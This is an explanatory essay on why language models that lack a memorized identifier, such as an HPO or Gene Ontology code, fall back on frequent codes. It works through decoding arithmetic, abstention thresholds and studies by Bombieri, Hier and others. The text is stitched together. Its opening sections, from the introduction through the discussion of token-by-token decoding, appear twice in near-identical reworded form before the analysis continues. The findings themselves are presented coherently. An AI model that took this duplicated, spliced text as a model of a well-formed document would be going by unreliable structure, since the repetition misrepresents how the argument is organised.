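# Why uncertain language models fall back on the most frequent memorized string

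## Identifiers, memorized text and what a model does when it is unsure

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly estimating which small piece of text is likely to come next. When someone asks it for an exact code, number or name that it has not memorized, it often gives a wrong one with no sign of doubt. One explanation is that the model falls back on another string of the same kind that was common in its training text. This is hard to test because a wrong code can come about in several ways, which all appear as the same error in a table of scores.

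Suppose a geneticist asks a chatbot for the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) code for palmar pits, small depressions in the skin of the palm. The HPO is a standard vocabulary for the signs and symptoms of disease. Each of its almost 19,000 entries has a code made up of the letters HP and seven digits. The chatbot can give five kinds of response.

| Response | Example | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
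| Correct recall | HP:0010610 | The code for palmar pits |
| Frequency fallback | HP:0001250 | A real and very common code, for seizure |
| Near neighbour | HP:0200041 | A real code for something similar, skin erosion |
| Invented identifier | HP:7777777 | A code in the right format that belongs to nothing |
| Abstention | "I don't know" | No code |

The words "palmar pits" give no clue to their code, HP:0010610, so a model has to memorize it. *From Memorization to Generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) contrasts arbitrary identifiers like this with lexicalized ones. The codes for ataxia (HP:0001251) and tremor (HP:0001337) are also arbitrary, while the gene symbol TP53 visibly abbreviates "tumor protein p53". A model that has never seen a particular gene symbol can still construct a plausible one from the gene's name. It can't do this with an arbitrary code, so these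 codes are a good place to look for frequency fallback.

The wording of the question also matters. In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) asked two models "What is the HPO ID for" each term and told them to return only the code. That is a sensible way to get answers a program can score, but it leaves the models very little room to abstain.

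### From probabilities to an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words, or short groups of digits. A typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of them. At each step the network computes a score for every token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of a whole string is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end.

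As Aboulalaâ (2026) stresses in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, the network outputs a distribution over its entire vocabulary, and picking a token from it is a separate decision, known as decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.45 comes up 45% of the time. Lowering a setting called temperature gives the leading tokens a larger share of the probability, and at zero only the top token is left, which is the same as greedy decoding. Much of the evidence on identifiers comes from tests at low temperature. Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, for example, ran their main test of ontology codes at temperature 0.

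The probabilities come from two rounds of training. In the first, the network learns only to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. The second, post-training, usually begins with example dialogues in which an assistant answers well, then uses comparisons in which people, or a model trained on their choices, pick the better of two answers. Many systems then go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

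The second round of training uses far less text but can still change what a model says by default. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, measured how often the stock phrase "As an AI language model" appears in the published training data of two model families. It never appears in the Pile, an older collection of training text, and appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer one. In the example dialogues, it appears 2,664 times per billion. Training OLMo 2 on 0.65 billion tokens of dialogue made this kind of first-person talk normal, which four trillion tokens of ordinary text had not done. Dialogue training could make "I don't know" normal in the same way, so results from base models do not automatically apply to chatbots.

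### The claim as a mixture

The simplest way to write the frequency explanation down is as a mixture of two sources:

P(s | question) = λ·[s is the true string] + (1 − λ)·π(s)

Here s is any candidate string. The bracket equals 1 for the right answer and 0 for everything else. λ is the strength of specific recall, from 0 (no trace of this fact) to 1 (perfect memory), and π(s) is how common s is among strings of that type. The formula is an illustration and was not derived from measurements. Studies of networks' internals would be needed to tell whether they contain anything like two separate terms.

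If the memory is weak, with λ = 0.02, and the most common code makes up 4% of all the codes in the training text (π = 0.04), the common code gets a probability of 0.98 × 0.04 = 0.0392. The true code gets about 0.02, because it is too rare for the second term to add much. The remaining probability, about 94%, is spread over thousands of other codes.

A decoder that always picks the single most probable string would give the same wrong answer, the common code, to all of a thousand different questions of this difficulty. Sampling from the same probabilities would produce that code about 39 times, the right answer about 20 times and other answers about 940 times, and an experimenter would hardly notice the bias. The fallback therefore depends partly on the decoding method, and a result obtained at temperature 0 is a poor guide to how often users would see that code from a chatbot that samples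 its answers.

In the example, a little recall is enough to prevent the fallback, because the true code becomes more likely than the common one once λ exceeds 0.04/1.04, or roughly 0.038. If no code made up more than a thousandth of the total, a λ of about 0.001 would be enough. Frequency fallback should therefore be worst where a few strings dominate, as in the HPO. Hier and colleagues counted 272,060 annotations that link HPO terms to diseases. A small number of terms account for a large share of these annotations, and 40.4% of terms have none.

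Abstention is the most probable response only if it is more probable than the common code, not just the true one. If the model abstains with probability α, the probability of every code is multiplied by 1 − α. With the numbers above, α must be at least about 0.038, all of it on a single phrase, because "I don't know" and "I'm not sure" count as separate responses.

Ordinary web text is unlikely to supply that much. Pages with HPO codes on them are mostly databases, tables and papers whose writers had looked the codes up, and people rarely publish a page to say they don't know a code. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) offers some direct evidence from eight small models without post-training. About 4% of answers from English GPT-2 models contained a hedge such as "not sure" or "perhaps", whether the questions were inside or outside the range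 of the training text. In Japanese models, trained partly on Wikipedia, the rate never rose above 0.7%. A model trained only on Classical Chinese hedged more on familiar questions (8.3%) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%), apparently because its sources often introduce a confident answer with a courtly formula like "this foolish minister does not know".

In these models, hedging reflects the style of the training text and has little to do with whether the answer is right. The 4% pools every hedging word anywhere in a sampled answer, so any one phrase would fall well below the threshold of 0.038. The result is a weak guide to large base models because the largest of the eight models has only 1.56 billion parameters and the count relies on keywords.

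Post-training can raise α, but does not always. On *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark built around unanswerable questions, post-training increased abstention overall, but the stage that used reinforcement learning on checkable answers reduced it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a plausible reason. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 2% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

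### Why decoding one token at a time complicates the claim

So far the decoder has compared whole strings. Actual greedy decoding never does that, and the difference matters for identifiers.

In a hypothetical registry, the code 100 has probability 0.40, 210 has 0.32, and 220 has 0.28. Each digit is one token. The first digit is 1 with probability 0.40 and 2 with probability 0.60, because 210 and 220 both start with 2. Greedy decoding picks the more likely digit, 2. The next digit is then 1 with probability 0.32/0.60, or about 0.53, so greedy decoding picks 1 and then 0. The output is 210, although 100 is the most frequent code.

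Greedy decoding can miss the most probable sequence in other cases too. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives a four-token example in which taking the second most probable token at the second step leads to a more probable sequence than the greedy one. Beam search, which keeps several partial strings at once, would find 100 here with a beam width of two, but Aboulalaâ notes that conversational systems have largely abandoned it. Sampling one digit at a time avoids this problem and returns 100 in 40% of draws, which matches its probability.

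HPO codes have the same branching structure. Hier and colleagues found that 34% of them start with 000, and tokenizers split the seven digits into predictable chunks. The first choice is therefore between large families of codes, and a family of moderately common codes can have a higher total probability than one very common code that stands alone. Greedy decoding favours a frequent beginning and then a frequent continuation of it. The result will usually be a common string, but even in this idealized setting it is not necessarily the most frequent one.

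For abstention the effect is much larger. Every code begins with "HP", so at the first token "I" or "Sorry" competes with the combined probability of all the codes. If α in the earlier example is raised to 0.10 and all of it goes to "I don't know", that sentence is almost three times as probable as the most common code (0.10 against about 0.035). Greedy decoding still writes "HP", because the codes together hold 0.90, and after "HP:" the model can't naturally switch to "I don't know". Abstention now needs about half of the total probability, compared with less than 4% when whole strings are compared. A model might therefore produce a code to which it assigns very little probability.

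## Identifiers, memorized text and what a model does when it is unsure

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly estimating which small piece of text is likely to come next. When someone asks it for an exact code, number or name that it has not memorized, it often gives a wrong one with no sign of doubt. One explanation is that the model falls back on another string of the same kind that was common in its training text. This is hard to test because a wrong code can come about in several ways, which all count as the same error in a table of scores.

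Suppose a geneticist asks a chatbot for the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) code for palmar pits, which are small depressions in the skin of the palm. The HPO is a standard vocabulary for the signs and symptoms of disease. Each of its almost 19,000 entries has a code made up of the letters HP and seven digits. The chatbot could respond in five ways.

| Response | Example | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
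| Correct recall | HP:0010610 | The code for palmar pits |
| Frequency fallback | HP:0001250 | A real and very common code, for seizure |
| Near neighbour | HP:0200041 | A real code for something similar, skin erosion |
| Invented identifier | HP:7777777 | A code in the right format that belongs to nothing |
| Abstention | "I don't know" | No code |

A model has to memorize that the code for "palmar pits" is HP:0010610, because nothing in the words indicates the number. *From Memorization to Generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) contrasts arbitrary identifiers like this one with lexicalized ones. The codes for ataxia (HP:0001251) and tremor (HP:0001337) are arbitrary, while the gene symbol TP53 abbreviates "tumor protein p53". A model can construct a plausible gene symbol from the gene's name even if that symbol wasn't in its training data. It can't do this with an arbitrary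 code, so such codes are a good place to look for frequency fallback.

The wording of the question also matters. In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) asked two models "What is the HPO ID for" each term and told them to return only the code. This is a sensible way to get answers that a program can score, but it leaves the models very little room to abstain.

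### From probabilities to an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words, or short groups of digits. A typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of them. At each step the network computes a score for every token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of a whole string is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end.

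Aboulalaâ (2026) stresses in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the network's output is a probability distribution over the entire vocabulary, and that decoding, the choice of a token from it, is a separate decision. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.45 is chosen 45% of the time. Lowering the temperature setting gives the most probable tokens a larger share, and at zero sampling becomes greedy decoding. In *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024) ran their main test of ontology codes at temperature 0, so the behavior of greedy decoding is directly relevant to their evidence.

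The probabilities come from two rounds of training. In the first, the network learns only to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. This produces a base model. The second round, post-training, usually starts with example dialogues in which an assistant answers well, then uses comparisons in which people, or a model of their preferences, mark one of two answers as better. Many systems then go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

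The second round of training uses far less text than the first, but it can still change what a model writes by default. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traces the phrase "As an AI language model" through the published training data of two model families. The phrase never occurs in the Pile, an older collection of training text. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer collection, and 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues. In OLMo 2, 0.65 billion tokens of dialogue made this kind of first-person talk normal after four trillion tokens of ordinary text had not. Dialogue training could also make "I don't know" a normal response, so results from base models do not automatically apply to chatbots.

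### The claim as a mixture

The simplest way to write the frequency explanation down is as a mixture of two sources:

P(s | question) = λ·[s is the true string] + (1 − λ)·π(s)

Here s is any candidate string, and the bracket equals 1 if s is the right answer and 0 otherwise. λ is the strength of specific recall, from 0 (no trace of this fact) to 1 (perfect memory), and π(s) is how common s is among strings of that type. The formula is illustrative rather than measured. Finding out whether networks contain anything like two separate terms would require studying their internals.

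If the memory is weak, with λ = 0.02, and the most common code makes up 4% of all the codes in the training text (π = 0.04), that code gets a probability of 0.98 × 0.04 = 0.0392. The true code gets about 0.02, because it is too rare for the second term to add much. The remaining 94% or so is spread over thousands of other codes.

Given a thousand different questions of this difficulty, a decoder that always picks the most probable string would return the same wrong code, the common one, every time. Sampling from the same probabilities would return that code about 39 times, the right answer about 20 times, and assorted other answers about 940 times. The apparent strength of the bias therefore depends partly on the decoding method, and a result at temperature 0 is a poor guide to how often users of a chatbot that samples its answers would see that wrong code.

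A little recall is enough to escape the fallback, because the true code becomes more likely than the common one once λ exceeds 0.04/1.04, or about 0.038. If no code made up more than a thousandth of the total, the threshold would be about 0.001. Frequency fallback should therefore be worst where a few strings dominate, as in the HPO. Hier and colleagues counted 272,060 annotations linking HPO terms to diseases. A small number of terms account for a large share of these annotations, and 40.4% of terms have none.

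To be the most probable response, an abstention must be more probable than the common code, not just the true one. Giving abstention probability α multiplies every code's probability by 1 − α, so with the numbers above, α must be about 0.038 or more. All of that probability must be on a single phrase, because "I don't know" and "I'm not sure" compete with each other as well as with the codes.

Ordinary web text is unlikely to supply that much. Pages with HPO codes on them are mostly databases, tables and papers by people who had looked the codes up, and people rarely publish a page saying they don't know a code. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) offer some direct evidence from eight small models without post-training. They asked English GPT-2 models questions inside and outside the range of the training text and counted hedges such as "not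 sure" or "perhaps". About 4% of answers contained a hedge in either case. In Japanese models, whose training text included Wikipedia, the rate never rose above 0.7%. A model of Classical Chinese hedged more on familiar questions (8.3%) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%), apparently because its sources often introduce a confident answer with a courtly formula like "this foolish minister does not know".

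In these models, then, hedging reflects the style of the training text and has little to do with whether the answer is right. The 4% counts every hedging word anywhere in a sampled answer, so any one phrase would be well below the threshold of 0.038. The result is a weak guide to large base models because the largest of the eight models has only 1.56 billion parameters and the count relies on keywords.

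Post-training can raise α. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of tests with unanswerable questions, post-training increased abstention overall, but the stage that used reinforcement learning on checkable answers reduced it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a plausible reason. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 2% chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know".

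### Decoding one token at a time

So far the decoder has compared whole strings. Actual greedy decoding never does that, and the difference matters for identifiers.

Suppose a registry has three codes, 100, 210 and 220, with probabilities 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28, and each digit is one token. The first digit is 1 with probability 0.40 and 2 with probability 0.60, the sum for 210 and 220, so greedy decoding picks 2. The next digit is 1 with probability 0.32/0.60, about 0.53, so it picks 1, and then 0. The answer is 210, although 100 is the most frequent code in the registry.

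This can happen with any kind of text. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a four-token example in which choosing the second most probable token at the second step leads to a more probable sequence than the greedy one. Beam search, which tracks several partial strings at once, would find 100 here with a beam of two, but Aboulalaâ notes that conversational systems have largely abandoned it. Sampling one digit at a time avoids this problem and returns 100 in 40% of draws, matching its probability.

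HPO codes branch in the same way. Hier and colleagues found that 34% of them start with 000, and tokenizers cut the seven digits into predictable chunks. The first chunk therefore selects a large group of codes that share a beginning, and a group of moderately common codes can be more likely than one very common code whose beginning no other code shares. Greedy decoding favours a frequent beginning and then a frequent continuation of it. The result will usually be a common string, but even in this idealized setting it may not be the most frequent one.

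The effect is much larger for abstention. Every code begins with "HP", so the probabilities of all the codes add up at the first token, where "HP" competes with "I" or "Sorry". If α is raised to 0.10 in the earlier example and all of it goes to "I don't know", that sentence is almost three times as probable as the most common code (0.10 against about 0.035). Greedy decoding still writes "HP", because the codes together hold 0.90, and after "HP:" the model can't naturally switch to abstaining. Abstention therefore needs about half of the total probability to be chosen, compared with less than 4% if whole strings were compared.

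The mixture also leaves out two of the five responses, both of which real networks produce. It gives no probability to nonexistent codes, and because it uses the same π for every question, it yields a near neighbour only by accident. A real network only approximates the list of real codes, so it can combine individually likely chunks of digits into a code that nobody assigned. It also maps contexts with similar continuations to nearby internal vectors, so a question about palmar pits may bring up codes from text about other skin conditions.

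### Missed items and frequent wrong answers

There is good evidence that models miss rare identifiers. In *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024) asked GPT-4 for the codes of 18,800 HPO terms, and it got 8% of them right. They sorted the terms into twenty equal groups by how often each code appears in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers. GPT-4 had good accuracy only on the group with the most frequent codes.

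Frequency fallback and absence of memory both predict this. Two models could get the same 8% of terms right, with one answering HP:0001250, the code for seizure, on all the others and the second making up a new code every time. Their accuracy curves would be identical, but only the first model would show frequency fallback. Accuracy can even hide the effect, since a model that returned HP:0001250 for everything would be right about seizure. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about facts in general, that a correct completion can come from luck or a shallow association as well as from recall.

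If the claim is right, the same few strings should turn up as wrong answers to many unrelated questions, and they should be more common in training text than chance would predict. Bombieri and colleagues made this frequency comparison for ontology codes. *An evaluation of GPT models for phenotype concept recognition* (2023) lists the codes that two models most often extracted wrongly from text. GPT-3.5's lists include short stature (HP:0004322) and microcephaly (HP:0000252), which sound like common findings, but GPT-4's include less common-sounding ones such as cerebral hamartoma (HP:0009731) and palmar pits. Because the lists don't show how frequent each code is, and the source documents may have suggested some of the codes, they neither support nor undermine the claim.

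When a wrong code is both common and closely related to the right one, it is hard to tell why the model chose it. In the HPO hierarchy, "absence seizure" sits below "seizure", an example that *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) uses to explain the vocabulary. If a model answers HP:0001250, the code for "seizure", when asked about absence seizure, the error could come from either frequency or similarity. Asking about things that do not exist is one way to avoid this problem, since it sets λ to 0. Saynova and colleagues did this with invented people. Their example of the bias they were looking for is completing "Adam Doe was born in" with "London", an answer based on the phrase rather than the name.

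A wrong answer does not always mean that the model lacks the fact. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked each question in thirty paraphrases and under five decoding settings, then separated the errors that at least one variant corrected from those that none did. Only the errors that no variant corrected clearly fit a low λ. Across decoding settings, a Llama model's answers had the same wording only 34% of the time, while the labels for the type of error or success agreed 85% of the time. A study that keeps only the labels would therefore lose the wrong strings and the evidence they provide about frequency.

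## Ontology identifiers: the same wrong answers given again and again

The most direct test of the claim comes from Bombieri and colleagues, who asked four models for the codes of almost 100,000 labels and then checked whether the codes the models kept repeating were popular. Their article appeared in its final form in December 2026, but they tested models from 2023 and 2024, so the results are historical.

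The labels come from four vocabularies. The Gene Ontology describes what genes and their products do, with codes such as GO:0001822 for "kidney development". Uberon covers the anatomy of animals. ICD-10 is the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, and Bombieri and colleagues used its 11,494 less specific codes to keep costs down. Wikidata is a general knowledge base with about 100 million entries, of which they sampled 30,000, ranging from obscure to well known. All four use arbitrary identifiers, except that the first letter of an ICD-10 code indicates a broad group of diseases.

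The experiment used Pythia-12B, a base model trained on the Pile, and three chatbots: Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The prompt told the chatbots to give only the code for a label. Pythia only continues text, so it got an unfinished sentence (ending in "GO:" for the Gene Ontology) and could add up to ten tokens. The temperature was 0 throughout, and only the exact code counted as correct.

| Correct answers | Pythia-12B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
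|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology | 0.7% | 1.4% | 6.1% | 12.7% |
| Uberon | 0.0% | 0.03% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| ICD-10 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 24.9% | 37.5% |
| Wikidata | 0.0% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

### How few codes came back

The models got most labels wrong, and their wrong answers came from a small set of codes. The next table shows how many different codes each model produced, with the average number of labels per code in brackets.

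| Different codes (labels per code) | Pythia-12B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology, 42,854 labels | 1,353 (32) | 5,558 (7.7) | 7,182 (6.0) | 12,308 (3.5) |
| Uberon, 15,543 labels | 30 (518) | 237 (66) | 641 (24) | 2,971 (5.2) |
| ICD-10, 11,494 labels | 1,002 (11) | 3,288 (3.5) | 5,593 (2.1) | 6,633 (1.7) |
| Wikidata, 30,000 labels | 125 (240) | 8,817 (3.4) | 7,734 (3.9) | 15,539 (1.9) |

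A model that picked Gene Ontology codes at random would return about 27,000 different ones, or one for every 1.6 labels. All four models repeated codes far more often. Similar labels could cause some of this repetition, since a model might give the code for "heart valve morphogenesis" to a dozen other labels about the heart. But they seem unlikely to explain all of it in Pythia, which used 30 codes for all of animal anatomy.

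Nine of those 30 codes don't exist. Pythia gave the other 21 as answers for about 88% of the labels, an average of about 650 labels per code. PubMed, the archive of biomedical literature that supplied part of the Pile, contains only 49 of the 15,543 Uberon codes. If Pythia's 21 real codes were among those 49, this would be close to a pure case of frequency fallback. But Bombieri and colleagues left Uberon out of their popularity analysis because the models did so badly on it.

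Most of the wrong Gene Ontology codes were real codes attached to the wrong labels. Invented codes caused between 6% (GPT-3.5) and 12% (Gemini) of the errors. Fewer than one in 200 seven-digit numbers is a Gene Ontology code, so random guesses would rarely produce a real one. Guessing within the ranges where real codes cluster would work better, but probably not well enough to produce a real code nine times out of ten. The models were mostly reproducing codes they had memorized.

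The pattern looks different for ICD-10, where invented codes accounted for 30% of GPT-4's errors and 54% of Pythia's. This is perhaps because ICD-10 codes have a regular structure that a model can imitate without having memorized the codes.

The models also repeated invented codes. Pythia answered with about 144 nonexistent Gene Ontology codes some 2,900 times in total, an average of 20 times each. On Uberon it gave nine nonexistent codes about 1,900 times. Nonexistent codes are unlikely to have been common in the training text, so the frequency of the whole string can't explain these repeats. Greedy decoding can explain them, because it may produce the same string for many labels whether or not that string is a real code. Repetition is therefore weak evidence for frequency fallback unless the repeated codes are also popular.

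### Are the repeated codes popular ones?

To measure popularity, Bombieri and colleagues used Google to count the web pages that contain both a code and its label. They then sorted the codes of the Gene Ontology and ICD-10 into 50 buckets, from pairs that hardly ever appear together to pairs that do so on tens of thousands of pages. For each model they took the 500 codes that it repeated most often and calculated a ratio for every bucket:

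R = n_B / ((N_B / N) · k)

Here k is the number of repeated codes under study (500), n_B is how many of them are in bucket B, N_B is the number of codes in that bucket, and N is the number of codes in all buckets. The denominator is the number of repeated codes the bucket would contain if popularity made no difference.

Suppose a registry has 1,000 codes and we look at the 50 that a model repeats most. The most popular bucket has 20 codes, or 2% of the registry, so we would expect it to contain one of the 50. If it contains eight, R is 8. We would expect an unpopular bucket with 200 codes to contain ten of the 50. If it contains only two, R is 0.2.

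Bombieri and colleagues summarized the 50 ratios with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if R always rises with popularity and around 0 if the two are unrelated. The table shows this correlation alongside the same measure for accuracy.

| Correlation with popularity | Pythia-12B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology, accuracy | .850 | .924 | .993 | .982 |
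| Gene Ontology, repeated codes | .868 | .871 | .947 | none |
| ICD-10, accuracy | .692 | .901 | .933 | .919 |
| ICD-10, repeated codes | .901 | .827 | none | none |

GPT-4's accuracy on Gene Ontology codes correlates almost perfectly with their popularity, but the wrong codes it repeats are not especially popular. GPT-4 therefore gets rare codes wrong without falling back on common ones.

The coefficients show the direction of the bias but are a poor measure of its size. GPT-3.5 has the highest coefficient on the Gene Ontology (.947), but in an earlier version of the article, Bombieri and colleagues describe its trend as less prominent than Pythia's. Small buckets also make individual ratios unreliable. The minimum bucket size in that version was 35 codes. A bucket of that size should contain only 0.4 of the 500 repeated codes, so a single repeated code raises R to about 2.4.

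Pythia's result on ICD-10 needs to be read differently from the others. The model produced 1,002 different codes, but 62% were invented, which leaves about 380 real ones. Its 500 most repeated codes must therefore include more than a hundred invented ones, which belong to no bucket. The correlation of .901 covers at most 380 codes, which is practically every real code Pythia produced. It still points to a preference for popular codes, but not specifically among the most repeated ones.

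Bombieri and colleagues conclude that the weaker models repeat the codes they have probably seen most, while GPT-3.5 does so only marginally and GPT-4 not at all. Their figures support a slightly different conclusion, that the bias depends on how well a model knows the particular vocabulary. Of the eight combinations of model and vocabulary in the table, the bias appears in all five where the model got less than 7% of the labels right, and in none of the three where it got more than 12% right.

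GPT-3.5 shows the bias on the Gene Ontology, where it got 6% correct, but not on ICD-10, where it got 25% correct, although its size and training are the same. Eight combinations is a small sample, and the two vocabularies differ in other ways, such as how easy it is to invent a code. Still, the pattern fits the mixture model, in which a little specific recall is enough to outweigh a common code. The pattern also suggests that GPT-4 would show the bias on Uberon, where it got 1.3% of the labels right.

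Post-training doesn't seem to be what removes the effect. Gemini and GPT-3.5 are both chatbots, and both show it on the Gene Ontology.

### How far the inference goes

The claim is about training data, but Bombieri and colleagues had only search counts. Google doesn't disclose how it produces these counts, and they reflect the web at the time of the search, after the models were trained. The Pile was no longer available by then. As a check, Bombieri and colleagues compared the web counts for Gene Ontology codes with counts restricted to PubMed. The two had a correlation of .796, and the PubMed counts predicted Pythia's accuracy about as well as the web counts did (.865 against .850). This supports using web counts for Pythia, but nobody outside the companies can run the same check for the other three models. Bombieri and colleagues suggest repeating the work with OLMo, whose training text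 is open.

They also report that popularity "Granger-causes" accuracy on the Gene Ontology for all four models. Despite the name, this test only shows whether one ordered series helps predict another, so it adds little evidence beyond the correlations.

A less obvious problem is that the search counts a code only when its label is on the same page. The fallback should depend on how often the code appeared in the training data, with or without its label. Databases can list thousands of codes without labels, and a code that is common in such lists would look rare in this search. Hier and colleagues counted occurrences of the identifier alone in PubMed Central, which is a more relevant measure. I don't expect a better count to overturn the GPT-4 result, though, because the existing count predicts that model's accuracy at .982 and so can't be very noisy.

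Similarity, the rival explanation in the seizure example, is a more serious problem. Popular terms are often general, so a model that answered questions about specific terms with the code of a related, more general term would repeat popular codes even if it had no preference for frequent ones.

Word overlap between labels helps to judge this. Bombieri and colleagues compared the label in the question with the label of the wrong code using Jaccard similarity, the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both labels. "Heart valve morphogenesis" and "heart trabecula morphogenesis" share two of four distinct words and score 0.5. On the Gene Ontology, wrong answers averaged 0.149 for Pythia, 0.186 for Gemini, 0.301 for GPT-3.5 and 0.338 for GPT-4. Unrelated Gene Ontology labels often share a phrase like "regulation of", so Pythia's average may be only weak evidence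 that the labels are related.

Similarity therefore plausibly explains many of GPT-4's errors, and it could explain part of GPT-3.5's apparent bias. It explains Pythia's errors poorly, since Pythia's average word overlap on ICD-10 was practically zero and the few real codes it gave were still popular ones. Word overlap misses synonyms, so this comparison isn't conclusive. A cleaner test would measure whether the model picks the more common candidate when the candidates are equally close to the label in meaning.

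For all four models, overlap on the Gene Ontology was higher when the label in the question was popular. A model that has partly memorized a term may answer with a closely related one, while a model that hasn't memorized it at all may answer with something less related. If so, frequency fallback would occur mainly with the rarest labels.

The prompts also left the models almost no room to abstain. Bombieri and colleagues attribute the errors to the models' objective of "providing responses at all costs", but because the prompts requested only a code, the experiment can only show which code a model gives when it must give one.

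A preference for popular codes is a weaker finding than the claim that uncertain models return the single most frequent string. If they always did, a model would have only one wrong answer for a whole vocabulary. Pythia had over a thousand different wrong answers for the Gene Ontology, so the label must have had some influence on the choice. The averages don't show how unevenly the codes were used, and one code may well have accounted for a large part of Pythia's answers. R depends only on which codes are among the 500 most repeated, not on their order, so it would be the same whether the most frequent code on the web came first or last on that list.

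### Whether a stable answer is a memorized one

The same wrong code for many labels is one kind of repetition. Another is the same code every time for one label, and Bombieri and colleagues studied this too, in the hope that stable answers would reveal which codes a model has memorized. They took 20 random labels from each bucket, 1,000 in all, and questioned GPT-3.5, Gemini and Pythia in three ways. They repeated the prompt ten times at temperature 0, then ran it at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, and then asked in five languages while leaving the label in English. For each label they calculated

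PI = 1 − (U − 1)/(M − 1)

where M is the number of prompts and U the number of different answers. PI is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if they all differ.

Getting the same answer from repeated prompts at temperature 0 did not indicate accuracy. For the rarest Gene Ontology labels, GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same answer every time, and it was never right. Stability under changes in temperature was a much better indicator. Across buckets, its correlation with accuracy on the Gene Ontology was .950 for GPT-3.5, .813 for Gemini and .795 for Pythia. For stability under changes in language, the correlations were .850, .743 and .581. The coefficients for ICD-10 were mostly lower (.613 to .874 for temperature), but all were statistically significant.

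GPT-3.5's answers to rare labels scattered when the temperature was raised. If the model had put most of its probability on one common code whenever it didn't know the answer, that code would have kept appearing. The winning code at temperature 0 therefore often had only a narrow lead, as in the earlier worked example, and this study's counts of repeated codes are likely to be higher than a chatbot user would see.

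PI is a rough measure for this purpose because it doesn't reflect how often each answer occurs. Eleven answers split nine, one and one get a PI of 0.8, and so do eleven split four, four and three, but only the first split would suggest a dominant code.

Bombieri and colleagues infer that a stable answer is probably memorized and correct, and that an unstable one may come from too little exposure in training. Both inferences have exceptions. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested Qwen and Llama models on trivia and science questions and looked for wrong answers that kept the same meaning at temperature 0 and in 15 samples at temperature 0.5. On the science questions, larger models made far fewer unstable errors, but the number of stable errors held steady or rose slightly. Stable errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' errors, and a user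 who asks again after one of these will get the same wrong answer.

Common misconceptions in the training text could cause such errors, but Tan and colleagues did not test this. They found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a stable one. If the errors came from a source that all models share, such as whatever answer is most common on the web, the two models should agree more often. However, these questions have ordinary words as answers, and models may behave differently with arbitrary codes.

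Post-training could also cause stable errors specific to one model. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models memorize false statements from their own output, with similar memorization scores under two reinforcement learning algorithms. Scores were generally negative for hallucinations that came with an incorrect final answer. This would make sense if rewarding a correct answer also reinforces any false statements made on the way to it. A model could repeatedly produce a string learned this way even if the string wasn't frequent in the original training text.

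Stable output can also be invalid in the same way each time. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had to select genes from a table in the prompt. Claude returned 20 identifiers per run that weren't in the table, and these recurred from run to run. ChatGPT and Gemini returned no identifiers from outside the table.

When a model's answers are unstable, it may have stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) covers 13 models and finds that many questions are answered correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another, with mismatch rates above 23% in some cases. Stability averaged over many codes is a useful hint about memorization, but it is a poor guide to any single answer.

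### The wrong phenotype codes of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

If popularity on the web determines the wrong answers, different models should make the same mistakes. *An evaluation of GPT models for phenotype concept recognition* allows a rough comparison. The study had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 list the HPO code for every sign or symptom in 228 medical abstracts and 454 short notes from physical examinations, using seven prompts at temperature 0.

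The article lists the five most common wrong codes for each model and prompt. A few codes recur across a model's lists, while the others change. "Poor wound healing" (HP:0001058) and "cerebral hamartoma" (HP:0009731) are on all seven of GPT-4's lists. "Intellectual disability, profound" (HP:0002187) is on six of GPT-3.5's seven lists, but those seven lists contain about 20 different codes, and the lists for the second and third prompts share none. Seizure, the obvious candidate for a common code, appears only once, on a GPT-3.5 list.

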